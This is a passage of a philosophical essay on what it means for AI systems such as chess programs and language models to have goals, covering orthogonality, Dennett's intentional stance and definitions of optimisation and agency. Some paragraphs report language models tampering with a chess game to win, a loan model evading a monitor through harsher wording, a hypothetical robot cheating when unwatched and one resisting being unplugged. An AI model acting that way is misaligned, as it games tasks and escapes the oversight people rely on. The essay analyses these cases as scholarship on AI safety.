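There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and promises to create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, treats such cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis,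 on which more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any given environment. The cases do not contradict a weaker thesis, on which more or less every such pair is compatible in some environment. Omohundro allowed for similar exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

Häggström concludes that a superintelligence could, and sometimes would, reflect on its final goals, but would rarely revise them. He also rejects the distinction between two kinds of intelligence, because every aspect of intelligence he can think of would serve some goal.

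The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips couldn't outgrow that goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the paperclip goal, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. His answer has the same weakness as the blog post's argument about chess. The post's author defines a goal so that it can't reach beyond the search space, and Häggström defines one so that it hardly ever changes, but we can't predict from either definition how a particular machine will behave.

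Häggström takes one objection more seriously. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them is enough to make it act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal. Häggström doubts that all three suppositions are true, but he doesn't rule it out. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even the third is less reassuring than it looks. Many philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it. They tend to say that a person who discusses ethics brilliantly but remains unmoved isn't making real moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that writes excellent ethics papers and then turns everyone into paperclips, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

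Critics pressed Müller and Cannon on similar points in an online discussion soon after their paper came out. One asked readers to imagine being stuck in a simulation full of unconscious characters, where the real human race will escape eternal torture only if White wins a certain game of Go. The critic argued that a person in that position would bribe and scheme to make White win. They could consider every ethical thought on the list but would find most of them beside the point. Another objected that, under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can consider any proposition but need not be moved by it.

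Müller and Cannon replied that, on their interpretation, the thesis implies that the agent can't consider such things at all. That version is easier to refute, but the thesis's defenders don't accept it. Müller and Cannon also conceded that there might have to be a fixed goal by which to judge the others, and that they had no theory of how such judgements work. This concession is significant because Häggström's argument about paperclips starts from the idea that a system needs an existing standard to judge a new goal.

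### Whether new means require revisable ends

The dilemma depends on a link between the ability to find means outside a frame and the ability to revise ends. Müller and Cannon's examples do not establish this link. The general who gives up a battle does so to win the war, so she has changed her means and kept her end. The adult who lets a child win probably wasn't playing mainly to win. The general's example would support the argument only if she decided that the war was not worth winning. Generals do sometimes decide this, but skill at moving troops between battles is not enough to explain why.

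Work on reinforcement learning gives a more direct reason to think that an agent can have one of the two abilities without the other. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* describes an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it understands its situation and makes no mistakes, it can't choose grapes over cheese. More complex versions of this agent can plan, deliberate and control their impulses, but they do all of this for the same reward.

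Sripada considers several ways of freeing the agent from its reward function. A larger world gives it more routes to the cheese but no reason to prefer grapes. Randomness only makes it less predictable. If its designers let it learn which reward function to have, it would need a higher-level standard for choosing one, and it couldn't revise that standard by the same process. Sripada uses this to argue that such agents are not morally responsible for what they do. If he is right about how they work, an agent could become much better at finding unusual means to its end without becoming any more able to revise that end.

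However, Sripada's argument is about the reward function, and Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a network's outputs no longer depend on the reward function once training is over. Engineers could use the same reward throughout training and still end up with a network whose aims shift as it reasons. Dung relies on a similar link between reward and goals when he defends the orthogonality thesis. He notes that engineers can train systems to excel at almost any reward, even one as simple as a video game score. He argues that to undermine the thesis, critics would have to show that a system can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of real-world skills that a superintelligence would have.

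Müller and Cannon's best defence may lie in that open question. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the frame problem rules out a highly intelligent system with arbitrary values. So many variables interact in the real world that no physical computer could work out the value of every possible outcome, so a system needs some sense of what is relevant before it starts calculating. Language models get theirs from human writing, and they absorb human values along with the knowledge. If this is the only practical way to build a machine that can move between frames, such machines will tend to have something like human values, even though logic does not require it.

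There are two reasons for caution about this. First, chess programs pursue a fixed goal very effectively by estimating, even though Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations make exhaustive calculation impossible. The real world is far messier than a chessboard, so the comparison doesn't refute Heylighen, but it shows that a goal can guide a search that nobody could complete. Second, a system can learn what people value without sharing those values, just as a good con artist understands very well what matters to the victim.

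New means and revisable ends are therefore not logically linked, although training may produce both together. The other half of the dilemma is stronger. Häggström starts with a superintelligence, so he doesn't have to explain how a chess program would learn that it has a plug. Getting better at chess won't teach it this, because no position on the board contains information about plugs. Somebody has to give it data about the outside world and outputs that can affect it. Until then, a program like AlphaZero could improve at chess indefinitely without becoming anything like Omohundro's robot.

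### Deutsch on fixed goals and created objectives

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from a 2019 collection on AI, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the way engineers improved chess programs also limits them. A chess program can't examine every possible continuation, and according to Deutsch, every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising lines of play. He writes that a program's inability to consider other aims, such as playing for the most interesting position instead of the win, was designed in by engineers, and that this "disability is the very means by which it plays chess".

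"Every improvement" is too strong, since faster hardware also let programs examine more positions. But the point about selection is sound, and Monte Carlo tree search is a good example of it.

Deutsch contrasts these programs with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think as people do. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, invent a new game, or abandon a winning line because another looked more fun. Deutsch accepts that the pursuit of understanding is a kind of search through a space of ideas too large to examine in full. Unlike a chess program's search, it has no objective set in advance. In his words, "Objectives are ideas like any others", and a thinker creates and revises them during the search. Margaret Boden and Geraint Wiggins, who study creativity, also discuss changing a search space from within. Deutsch concludes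 that engineers will never produce an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

Deutsch made a related point more recently. In September 2025 he spoke with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at an event described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, could tell the story of how it did this and why it decided to work on that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. His comments in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* explain why the story matters to him. He says human thinking is "primarily about choosing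 motivations", rather than mechanically turning them into actions.

By that standard, it matters a great deal who picked the problem. If a user had told GPT-8 to work on quantum gravity, the true answer to "why this problem?" would be that the user asked it to. A persuasive story about choosing the problem would not show that GPT-8 had chosen it, because a language model trained on scientists' memoirs could produce such a story whether or not it had chosen anything.

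### Where the two accounts differ

Deutsch, Müller and Cannon all think that a chess program can't look beyond chess, that better play won't change this, and that a machine with general intelligence could question the goal its makers gave it. None of them infers that such a machine would be harmless. Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, in the same way that people are. Müller and Cannon say that there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might come to accept that view, though they don't advocate it themselves.

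Müller and Cannon differ from Deutsch over what happens when a machine questions its goals. They describe this as reflection that can lead to ethical insight, as if there were better goals to discover. Deutsch describes it as invention, in which the machine guesses at new objectives, criticises them and keeps revising, with no final test to show that it has found the right one. He expects an AGI to acquire decent values much as children do, by growing up in a decent society.

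This gives Deutsch an answer to Häggström that Müller and Cannon don't have. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges every proposed goal by a single supreme standard. A thinker of Deutsch's kind instead has many ideas about what matters, and can use any of them to criticise the rest. Häggström allows that people may have no final goals. His argument shows that a system with one supreme goal will usually protect it, but not that every highly intelligent system must have one.

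Deutsch also argues that means and ends are connected, because forcing someone to direct all their creativity at one obsession makes them worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is human prehistory, when he thinks cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years. If the same is true of machines, a paperclip maximiser would get stuck long before it could take over the world.

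But those cultures, as he describes them, restricted which ideas people could have. That is different from giving people a fixed aim and letting them think of anything that might serve it. Shannon's imaginary program follows every legal line of play to the end of the game, yet its goal is exactly as fixed as that of a program that examines only a few moves. Practical chess programs have combined a fixed goal with narrow attention because engineers use the goal to decide which lines of play to skip. Someone determined to prove a particular theorem, by contrast, may borrow ideas from anywhere.

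Deutsch, Müller and Cannon all grant that some possible machine could leave its frame, whereas the blog post's author thinks this is impossible by definition. For Deutsch and for Müller and Cannon, a chess program considers only chess moves because of how engineers built it. That explains why AlphaGo could not have considered bribing Lee Sedol, but it does not show that "winning" means only choosing moves. Similarly, a locked door keeps a prisoner in a cell, but it does not show that the prisoner's wish to go home is only a preference about where to stand in the cell.

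## The view that goals are whatever best predicts behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing against a chess computer can work out what it will do next. This was a more practical question than Samuel's, about who had put a purpose into a machine, or Müller and Cannon's, about how far a machine could look beyond the problem its makers gave it. Dennett described three ways to predict the computer's moves, which he called stances. One of them, treating the computer as a rational opponent, leads to an account of what it is to have a goal.

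### Three stances towards a chess computer

From the physical stance, the player predicts what the computer will do using its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace every pulse of electricity through the circuits until the machine printed its move, but Dennett calls the job "pointless and herculean". People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

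From the design stance, the player ignores what the computer is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that proposes strategies. Someone who has the program can predict the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, and the prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. A human opponent therefore has to rely on the intentional stance, which means listing the legal moves, working out which is best for someone who wants to win, and expecting the computer to choose it. A competent player can often do this without seeing the program's scoring formula.

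More precisely, the player asks which move would be most rational for the computer, given its goals, constraints and information. The goals are checkmate and lesser aims such as winning pieces. The constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information includes where the pieces are, but it might also include facts about the opponent, such as a fondness for exchanging knights and bishops.

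These predictions fail if the computer's design has a flaw, or if the player is worse at chess than the computer. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, observes that Lee Sedol could predict AlphaGo's moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do to win. That method failed for move 37. But knowing a system's goal can let us predict the result even when we can't predict the moves. Anyone who expected AlphaGo to win every game, because it was trying to win and was very good at Go, would have been right about four of the five.

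Dennett thinks it is a mistake to keep asking whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player who talks about its "information-store and goal-specifications" makes the same predictions as one who talks about what it thinks and wants. Choosing a stance is a practical decision, and the same person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to reprogram it and the physical stance to repair it.

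Nobody has to take the intentional stance, but the patterns it reveals do not depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the worry that goals are just a convenience for people who can't do the physics, by imagining Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett pictures these Martians looking at Wall Street and seeing only clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids. He argues that they would miss something real, because a broker could place the same order with many different movements of the hands or vocal cords, and what these movements have in common is that each is a way of buying the shares.

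### The queen that came out too early

Attributing a goal or belief to a program can be useful even if nothing in its code matches it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses Dennett's story of a programmer who complained of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to the statement "I should get my queen out early".

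No designer wrote in the habit of bringing the queen out early, and presumably no designer wanted it, since an exposed queen is a liability. The habit is awkward for Samuel's view because it comes from the programmer's rules but works against the programmer's purpose. However, it is only a poor means of winning, and the program still plays to win.

Cummins gives several accounts of what could make such a description true. The program might consider its pieces in order, lowest-rated first, and get to the queen only when no other piece has a good enough move. If its scoring rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, it will get to the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be weak, and good opponents might frustrate them until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins suggests, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's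 goal.

He also considers a program with a plain instruction to bring the queen out early, and argues that even this program doesn't *think* it should. It carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It can't reason from the instruction or weigh evidence against it.

Someone who has watched the program play only strong opponents can't tell these cases apart. Against a beginner who ignores the centre, though, the program with weak tactics will leave its queen on its starting square, while the one with the instruction will bring it out as usual. Neither program will play differently after losing a hundred queens, whereas a player who merely believed that early queen moves were good might.

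Dennett can accept all of this, because each difference affects behaviour in some situation. But then the best description depends on which situations it has to cover. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" describes the program well enough for an opponent to beat it in a tournament, but not for a programmer to repair it.

### The vending machine and the sleeper's robot

Someone can predict a machine's behaviour from its goals and still agree with Searle that those goals are only derived from ours. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that human purposes are derived too. He traces the chapter to a discussion with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which he suggested starting with a very simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts.

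Dennett describes a soft-drink machine in the United States that goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter. If someone ships it to Panama, the quarter-balboa coins that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 set off the same state, because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. Accepting a balboa is a mistake in the United States. But if the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the state now means that the machine has received a balboa, and accepting a quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing until someone sees a use for it.

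Fodor and Searle could accept all of this about a vending machine, but they disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose a man called Jones arrives, without realising it, on a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When he sees one, does he think it is a horse or a schmorse? Defenders of intrinsic intentionality hold that there is a fact about what Jones really thinks, even if no observer could discover it. Dennett regards Jones as a much fancier vending machine, and thinks that when two interpretations are equally well supported, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

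His main argument concerns someone who wants to be alive in 2401 and has to sleep in a capsule until then. The sleeper can't count on distant descendants to look after the capsule, so he builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other people's robots, which compete for the same supplies. Because its owner is unconscious, it must make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Yet if artefacts have only derived purposes, everything this robot seems to want is derived from the sleeper's wish to survive.

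Dennett then compares the robot to us. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as "survival machines" that natural selection built for genes, which cannot act for themselves. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived from the sleeper's, our purposes are derived in the same way from those of our genes.

Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the sleeper is a conscious engineer with a purpose to pass on, while genes have no purposes and natural selection has no foresight. A defender of intrinsic intentionality can say that human purposes can't be derived from genes because genes had none to pass on. Dennett answers that selection still favours designs for reasons, since hearts spread because they pump blood and not because of the rhythm of their beating. But a reason why something spread isn't obviously a purpose, and a defender may conclude that purposes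 first appeared with minds. The comparison doesn't settle that dispute, though it does make it harder to argue that a machine can't have purposes of its own merely because somebody built it for a reason.

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a middle position. He agreed that a machine's designed functions come from its engineers, but he thought the sleeper's robot could acquire meanings of its own by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when an internal state is acquiring its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, and he questioned whether anything marks that line.

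For many AI systems, including AlphaZero, training has a fairly definite end, but that doesn't settle what a system has learned to aim at. The training of the maze system that Hubinger and colleagues imagined would support "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well, just as the vending machine's state fits quarters and balboas equally well.

Whichever side is right about people, the examples show that a derived purpose can come to conflict with the interests it first served. The sleeper's robot may take up projects that harm the sleeper. Dennett also points out that people can learn to ignore what serves their genes and decide for themselves what matters most, for example by choosing not to have children.

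### What the stance implies about the edge of the board

Suppose a chess program has played thousands of games and made only legal moves. Dennett's three ingredients (goals, constraints and information) allow three descriptions of the program that all predict the same games. Its goal may be to win by legal moves. Its goal may be to win by any means, but it can output only moves. Or its goal may be to win by any means, but it has no information that anything exists apart from the board.

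AlphaZero's record counts against saying "it wants to win" in the ordinary sense. When we say this about a person, we assume that they have hands, know about money and could think of cheating. Predicting from those assumptions that AlphaZero would try bribery would have been wrong in every game. "It wants to win by legal moves" is a safer description, and it is close to how Dennett saw the chess computers of 1971. He called their rationality "pinched and artificial" because they were machines only for playing chess.

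If nobody alters the program, it makes no practical difference which of the three descriptions we choose, but the choice matters once a system has other things it could do. Suppose a chess robot with a camera and an arm is losing in each of 200 games, and could slide a rook to a better square while its opponent looks away. If it never does so, "it wants to win by legal moves" has made a correct prediction that could have been wrong. If the robot cheats in 190 of the games, and holds back whenever its opponent is watching, "it wants to win" predicts its behaviour far better. If it shifts a rook in three games, whether or not this helps, the best explanation may be a loose motor, and we should take the physical stance.

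On this view, we find out how far a goal extends by comparing predictions with behaviour, and some researchers have developed formal measures for this. Whether a chess program's goal extends beyond the board therefore depends on how that program behaves, not on the definition of a goal. The goal of Shannon's program was limited to the board, but the goals of the language models that tampered with a chess game after researchers told them to win extended beyond it, at least in the sessions where they tampered.

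The same standard should make us cautious about more alarming predictions. Omohundro started from his chess robot's goal and worked out what the robot would do. With the intentional stance, we usually infer the goal from the behaviour instead. A thousand brilliant games are good evidence of how a program will play the next one, but little evidence of what it would do to someone who tried to unplug it.

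### Applying the stance to language models

A chess program only plays chess, but ChatGPT can also write poems and debug code, so it is much less clear which goal would predict its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question partly through interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's. They define a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

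We therefore have to infer a program's beliefs and desires together. A chess program that brings its queen out early may want to win and mistakenly believe that this is a good opening, or it may want to lose and correctly believe that it is a bad one. We can only find out which by looking at the rest of its play.

A language model only produces text, which may not seem enough to count as action. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. One of OpenAI's models tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the other role. We would expect this from a player who had learned to see the other side's point of view, but a model that was simply influenced by the earlier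 text might do the same.

Coding agents, which are language models with tools such as code editors and web browsers, provide better evidence. They break a request into smaller goals, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally say that such an agent wants to satisfy the request and has beliefs about the state of the code. Their ability to change approach is especially important because it lets us predict that the agent will get the program working even when we can't predict how.

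Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations about this. Users set the agents' goals, so any desires we ascribe to them are "parasitic on explicit instructions". Agents also tend to start each session without memories of the last one. And because several stages of training and prompting shape their behaviour, what looks like a set of desires may be a mix of competing tendencies.

The first reservation matters less on Dennett's account than on Samuel's. Dennett takes the intentional stance towards chess computers regardless of their origin, and we can predict what an employee will do this afternoon from a goal their manager set this morning. The lack of memory is partly a design choice, since developers can let an agent keep notes between sessions. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because we can't use a collection of unrelated habits to predict what an agent will do somewhere new.

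Goldstein and Levinstein are most concerned about instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any single goal. They suggest two responses. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, one with the goal of writing a poem and another with the goal of winning at chess. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

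These responses differ widely on how far a model's goals extend. If each conversation has its own agent, that agent's goals may be no wider than the prompt, and ascribing them may tell us little more than reading the prompt would. A goal of pleasing the user could extend to anything a user might like, including false answers. Researchers could test for this goal by looking at cases where a user would clearly prefer a wrong answer. But if they explained away every failed prediction as another lie, the hypothesis would fit whatever the model did.

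Dennett observes that when someone surprises us, we first revise our view of what they know or want, and only later question whether they are rational. Our long record of predicting people successfully justifies this. We have a much shorter record with language models, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still an open question whether these models have beliefs and desires.

### Whether the stance comes too cheaply

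People will take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards almost anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic animation in which viewers saw simple shapes chasing and fighting each other, and ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding on the basis of superficial cues. They regard the stance as a practical strategy that shows nothing about whether a system really has intentions. They don't think better conversation would settle the matter either, since a more consistent chatbot might only create a stronger illusion.

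The animation and ELIZA show that an urge to ascribe goals to something is weak evidence that doing so is useful. For Dennett, the ascription has to yield good predictions, and it is worth making when predicting from the physics or the design is impractical. ELIZA's users could have predicted its replies much better by reading its short list of rules.

A thermostat is a harder case, because "it wants the room to be at 20°C" predicts its behaviour very well. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition", which roughly says that talk of goals is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. One temperature-sensitive switch accounts for everything a thermostat does, so adding a desire explains nothing more. A coding agent that might fix a fault by rewriting a function, installing a library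 or asking the user a question is a much better candidate for having goals.

Even when ascribing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour well, it can lead people to expect too much. Bridewell points out that when we say someone intends to do something, we ordinarily expect many other things of them. Someone who intends to walk to the bakery later will normally remember the plan, fit other errands around it and find another route if the road is closed. A program can meet one of these expectations and none of the others. AlphaGo chose moves as though it intended to win, but nobody could have relied on it to remember and carry out a plan to play again later.

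The difference between a goal and a habit matters in practice to AI safety researchers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want examples of systems that deceive strategically, meaning that they try to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit.

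Smith and colleagues give an example from AI of a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training data was designed to favour certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's written summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues think the model probably developed a reflex to use harsher words about some people, but it could have been planning to hide information from the monitor.

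They recommend changing a model's circumstances and beliefs in controlled ways and measuring how its behaviour changes. But they warn that for current language models the evidence may not determine which beliefs and goals to ascribe. Dennett could accept that in such cases there is nothing more to know, but an engineer about to install a better monitor needs to know whether the model plans around monitors or acts on reflex. A model that plans may find a way past the new monitor, while one with a reflex will probably keep using the same harsh words and get caught.

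## The view that goals are facts about the system itself

Defenders of the fourth position hold that a system's goal is a fact about the system itself and doesn't depend on what its designers listed or who is watching. An engineer choosing a monitor for a loan model wants to know this kind of fact, rather than which description of the model observers find convenient. Defenders have looked for this fact in three places: how a system responds to disturbance, whether its behaviour depends on the effects of that behaviour, and the history that produced the system.

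### Feedback and the torpedo

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The three called machines such as a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they rejected the common opinion that all machines have purposes. A clock's maker has a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't head towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can just as well fire it at random.

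Negative feedback makes the difference. The torpedo picks up signals from the target and steers to reduce the gap between its heading and the target's position. If the target moves, the signals change and the torpedo turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how this can fail when a machine corrects too strongly, so that it swings past its goal, then swings back even further. They saw the same thing in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients' hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

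This account distinguishes a machine's own goals from its maker's purpose, which Samuel treated as the same thing. A clock serves its maker's purpose but has no goals of its own. A torpedo, however, may pursue something its maker would hate. Suppose it homes in on engine noise, and the loudest engine nearby belongs to the ship that fired it. The torpedo will turn round and keep correcting its course until it hits that ship, using the same steering that would have taken it to the enemy.

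This view still partly depends on an observer, because Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this was vague, but argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, because someone who decides to drink chooses the purpose and not each movement of the arm. That may be right about the drinker, but it doesn't settle whether the torpedo's goal is the ship, the engine or the noise, since the same signals guide it to all three.

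### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without mentioning interpretation. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if someone pushes it. Balls bouncing around a billiard table don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues discussed doesn't either. It keeps water in the bottle, but nothing brings back a drop that is already outside.

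Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and tries to reduce this objective function:

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

The function is zero when x² is exactly 2 and positive otherwise. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program moves a little way downhill by subtracting a thousandth of the slope:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Programmers call this gradient descent. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the guess rises to 1.0040. The next two guesses are 1.0080 and 1.0120. After 100 steps the program has reached about 1.29, and after 300 about 1.41. It stops after roughly 1,300 steps, when the slope is almost zero.

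Suppose someone changes a number in the computer's memory while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. This one recovers from some changes but not others.

| Change made during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Guess becomes 3 | Falls to 2.916, then 2.840, and eventually returns to √2 |
| Guess becomes −1 | Settles on −√2 |
| Guess becomes 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops and gives 0 as its answer |
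| Guess becomes 20 | Jumps to about −11.8, then settles on −√2 |
| Guess becomes 30 | Jumps to about −78, then to about 1,802, and never settles |
| The 2 in (x² − 2) becomes 3 | Settles on a square root of 3 |

With this step size, the program returns to √2 from any positive first guess below about 15.9. If the guess is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, each step overshoots by more than the one before, so Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is too broad.

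The change in the last row gives the program a different target. The program still corrects disturbances to its guess, but it has no way to detect that the 3 should be a 2. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can redirect it like this. A robot that moves a vase to a particular spot is highly retargetable, because altering a few memory cells makes it move the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

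Flint treats the physical computer, not just the calculation, as the system in the square-root example, so pulling out the plug also counts as a disturbance. The program does nothing to correct it, but Omohundro's chess robot would block the socket. If we treat the target as a goal, how far the goal extends depends on which disturbances the system corrects, which we can find out by disturbing it. Flint imagines adding a robot to the valley to make sure the ball gets to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier, the ball alone will stop there, but the robot will lift it over. The target is the same with or without the robot, and it makes no difference whether the robot's designers thought about barriers.

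However, Flint does not say that everything of this kind has a goal. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, and may sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Flint counts it as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, and leaves aside whether optimisation requires intentions. The tendency also belongs to the whole system, including whatever the robot or program acts on. Flint thinks asking which part does the optimising can be like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Anyone who wants to credit the program itself with a goal will need a further argument.

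### Choosing the target set

The main difficulty is deciding what the target set is. *Defining optimization*, an essay on definitions like Flint's, considers the suggestion that whatever a system ends up doing is what it was optimising for. Flint's requirement that a system still reach its target after a disturbance rules this out in the simplest cases. The final arrangement of the billiard balls, for example, doesn't count as their target, because they would not reach it if we nudged one ball.

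It's harder to choose between target sets that overlap. The square-root program may have one target, √2, or two, √2 and −√2. Changing the guess to −1 makes the program settle on −√2, which is a permanent failure if it has one target and a recovery if it has two. The calculation is the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell from the physics which is right.

We also partly choose the size of the target set. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at best a very weak optimising system. It tends towards disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much smaller than the basin a target set has to be. Chess raises both problems, because a strong program's games usually end in positions where it has won by the rules, which are also situations where people regard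 it as the winner. To learn which of the two it tends towards, we would have to disturb the program in some unusual way, such as by making the official result differ from the position on the board.

This account still depends less on the observer than Rosenblueth and colleagues' did. Once we have named a target set, whether the system returns to it after a disturbance is a fact about the system.

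### Systems that would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. They introduce this causal test with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it isn't there for that purpose, and it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

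Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse can go either way, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

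Heading left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It should also change direction if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, because heading left is then the best way to end up on the right.

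The same approach can distinguish means from ends. The mouse's choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it eats. To find out whether the mouse cares about being in the right-hand square for its own sake, an experimenter can break the link between position and food by delivering cheese at random. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese, but if it goes on adjusting, it was aiming for the square itself. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds in the best possible way to each change.

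A thermostat shows how strict this test is. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the temperature falls below 20°C, so the heater stays on and the room keeps getting colder. Because the thermostat doesn't change its rule, it is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on above 20°C. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

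Under Flint's definition, by contrast, a room with a thermostat and a normal heater is an optimising system, because the temperature will recover if someone briefly opens a window. Flint's definition is about what happens when we disturb the temperature, while the causal definition is about what happens when we change the effect of switching on the heater.

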